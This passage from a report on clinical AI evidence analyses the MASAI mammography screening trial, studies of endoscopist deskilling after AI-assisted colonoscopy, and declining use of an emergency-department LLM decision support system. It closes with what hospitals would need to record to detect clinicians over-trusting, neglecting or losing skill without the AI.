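The Swedish MASAI trial changed how radiologists divide their work, and then followed the screened women for two years. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for the riskier examinations the software also marked suspicious spots. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, unlike in a deferral system such as CoDoC. The arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%.

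*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Their rate is a better measure of patient outcomes than the number of cancers detected, although it does not measure deaths.

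The group sizes and numbers of cancers below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

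The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the trial met its goal. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed in the years after screening, but the evidence does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes an 18% increase and a difference this small would often arise by chance.

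Sensitivity rose clearly, but the increase needs careful interpretation. Randomly formed groups of nearly equal size should contain nearly the same number of cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening than standard reading, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Apart from chance, the remaining 65 must be cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have troubled the woman. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second is overdiagnosis and leads to surgery and drugs that do the woman no good.

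MASAI had about eleven times as many participants as the Kenyan trial but recorded fewer of its main outcome events (175 interval cancers against 196 treatment failures). It could still support a useful conclusion because the system it tested saves radiologists almost half of their readings and is therefore worth having if women do no worse. AI Consult saves officers no time, so it is worth having only if it improves patients' care, which takes far more data to prove.

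We cannot tell from the design whether the extra detection came from the scores, the marks or concentrating double reading on high-risk examinations. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other studies that tested simpler arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 1.00 to 1.09). In the Korean AI-STREAM study, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, adding AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. Redistributing the readings and assisting the reader may therefore each work without the other, at least for detection.

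MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so other programmes may get different results. Its investigators plan to study the women's later screening rounds. If the AI-supported group then has fewer cancers than the other group, many of the 65 were found early. If the numbers are the same, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

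## What changes with repeated use: habit, ignored advice and loss of skill

The trials in live care report average effects over months of use, which can hide changes during that time. Clinicians may check the AI's advice less as they come to trust it, or stop reading it. They may also become better or worse at working without it.

The table extends the earlier worked example, in which the AI was right in 80% of cases and clinicians alone in 70%. As before, each switching rate is a share of the cases where only the AI, or only the clinician, is right.

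| | Advice opened | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 79% |
| Clinicians check less | 100% | 80% | 50% | 70% | 81% |
| Clinicians open half the advice | 50% | 30% | 15% | 70% | 74.5% |
| Unaided skill falls | 100% | 60% | 30% | 64% | 76.6% |

When clinicians check less, their accuracy rises, because this AI is usually right. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see the improvement but miss the increase in harmful switches from 3 to 5 per 100 cases. Accepting advice within a second or two of seeing it would be another warning sign.

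If clinicians have to open the advice, the usage log shows when they neglect it. If the advice appears automatically, they may ignore it, and the only sign is that their decisions match it no more often than they would if it were hidden.

A loss of skill can make the AI look more useful. If the clinicians' new mistakes are all in cases the AI gets right, as in the last row, their uplift grows from 9 points to 12.6, even though their decisions with the AI are worse than at launch.

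Repeated use can also improve how clinicians respond to AI advice. Wang and Baiocchi model clinicians who gradually learn when to trust the AI, which would increase helpful switches and reduce harmful ones. They also cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice, so a tool's first weeks may affect how clinicians use it for much longer.

### Fewer adenomas on days without AI

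The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, after which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

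The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months or so before the launch with those in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the launch, to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

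A lapse in attention is a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. On average, each performed only about 39 of the AI-assisted examinations in the analysis. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the AI may be less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

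The study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might miss more. But these counts probably overstate the extra work, because they cover only diagnostic examinations, and Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed doctors to do more diagnostic ones.

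The suspension may also have changed the mix of patients, because the centres took more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the later period were more often men, which should have raised the detection rate, and slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment accounts for sex and age, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The detection rate dropped by 15.1 percentage points among the five women and by 2.9 among the 14 men. At the centre with the highest initial rate, detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the centre with the lowest, the published counts imply a fall from 21.7% to 20.9%. Without the highest-scoring centre, the overall drop is 4.5 points and could be due to chance (−9.5 to 0.6). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates may have fallen back towards the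 average on their own.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating the result as a reason to retreat from AI. They suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole bowel lining, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply to this and other letters, three of the Polish study's authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez likewise calls it a signal that needs confirmation.

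If the effect is real, randomised trials may also overstate the software's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. Some of that gain could have arisen because doctors in those trials had become less attentive when they worked without AI. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, 2.9 points higher than without AI in the same months but 3.1 points lower than before the launch.

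### After the AI is taken away

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require laboratory confirmation.

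| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (0.76 to 1.12). That range runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 2, so a loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely. But the difference between the two studies' odds ratios could be due to chance, and the Norwegian measure leaves out small polyps.

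Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether, so any loss may be temporary. This would fit the idea that attention lapses while help is regularly available. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose any skill.

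### Do clinicians learn from the AI?

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors clearly benefited while they had the AI, but their own skill did not measurably improve. After adjustment for which doctor performed each examination, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted average suggests that they kept more than half of the gain, but it rose partly because several doctors with lower detection rates performed few examinations in that phase. A modest lasting gain could still have gone undetected.

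Other studies are more encouraging but have weaker designs. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations continued to improve when working without AI, while the others did not clearly change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years through ordinary practice.

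*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily account for the result.

What clinicians learn may depend on the interface. A box around a polyp shows a trainee where to look, but it often appears before she has had a chance to spot the polyp herself. A critique comes after she has made her own decision, and the falling number of red alerts in Kenya suggests that officers there learned from such critiques. Nobody has directly compared the two kinds of feedback.

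### Doctors who stop opening the advice

The clearest figures on neglect come from SHAKED, a decision support system for emergency departments built on several LLMs. A prospective study in *Nature Medicine* tested it for four weeks with 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift multiplied the odds that a doctor would open the system by 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

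Poor advice does not explain the decline in use, since reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers detected no adverse events. But appropriate advice can still add nothing to what a doctor already knows. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, but use was so low by the end that the study can't show what regular use would achieve.

Yesil, a physician who runs a health AI company, blames fatigue. That is plausible, but the number and kind of patients a doctor sees may also change during a shift. Tiredness late in a shift doesn't readily explain why use fell from one week to the next. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the system helped with. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 1.58 to 5.63), so they were at least partly selective about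 when they ignored it.

In older decision support, the corresponding problem is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they start dismissing them without much thought. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, but a high rate does not by itself show that something is wrong. About 88% of the sepsis alerts described earlier were false, so a clinician who dismissed every false alert and acted on every true one would have an override rate of about 88%. A clinician who dismissed 88% of alerts at random would have the same rate but would also ignore about 88% of the true ones.

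An override rate is therefore informative only if someone has independently judged whether the alerts were right, as a panel did for red alerts in the study by Agweyu and colleagues.

Alert fatigue and the neglect of SHAKED also need different remedies. Opening SHAKED took effort, so showing its advice automatically, as AI Consult does, might get doctors to use it more. But automatic advice interrupts clinicians, and if much of it is wrong or unnecessary, they may learn to dismiss it. Commenting only on clinically important differences between the clinician's plan and the system's, as ONCOCIN did, could reduce both problems.

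### What a hospital would have to record

Experiments by Vinas and colleagues using meaningless labels suggest that clinicians' own impressions are a poor way to detect these changes, so a hospital would need three kinds of record.

A hospital can silently record the AI's advice in every case, including those where nobody opens it. It can then compare how often clinicians agree with advice they have seen and advice they haven't, as the Madrid researchers did. If agreement with wrong advice rises over the months only when clinicians can see it, they are probably checking less. The record should include the model version, because a software update can change the rate of agreement even if clinicians behave as before. Running the same set of old cases through each version would show how much the advice had changed.

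To count helpful and harmful switches, a hospital also needs to record the clinician's answer before and after the advice. Asking for a first answer in every case would take time and make clinicians think before seeing the advice, which would change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. Asking in a random sample of perhaps one case in twenty would reduce both problems.

When the AI is accurate, even complete records contain few harmful switches. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong and the unaided pathologist right in only 34 of 5,264 pairs of readings. A hospital would need about 170 such cases in each period, or about 26,000 readings per period, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harmful switch rate from 35% to 50%. It would learn more quickly by giving clinicians test cases with planted errors, away from patient care, although people may be more careful when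 they know they are being tested.

The last record to keep is of how clinicians perform without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing work done with AI separately from work done without it, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Choosing the days without AI at random would keep their patients comparable to those seen on other days. The hospital would also need a baseline measure of performance from before the AI was introduced.

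Such an audit would need about 1,900 examinations in each period to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 24%. A hospital that performs 3,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the AI off on one day in ten would take more than six years to collect that many without AI, so hospitals would have to pool their data or turn the AI off more often. Clinicians could miss more polyps on the extra days without AI, especially trainees, who gained most from it in Norway.

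Even a clear fall would not prove that the AI caused it, because patients, staff and workload also change over time. Introducing the AI at different clinics on different dates, as Wang and Baiocchi recommend for trials, would provide a comparison group until the last clinic started using it.
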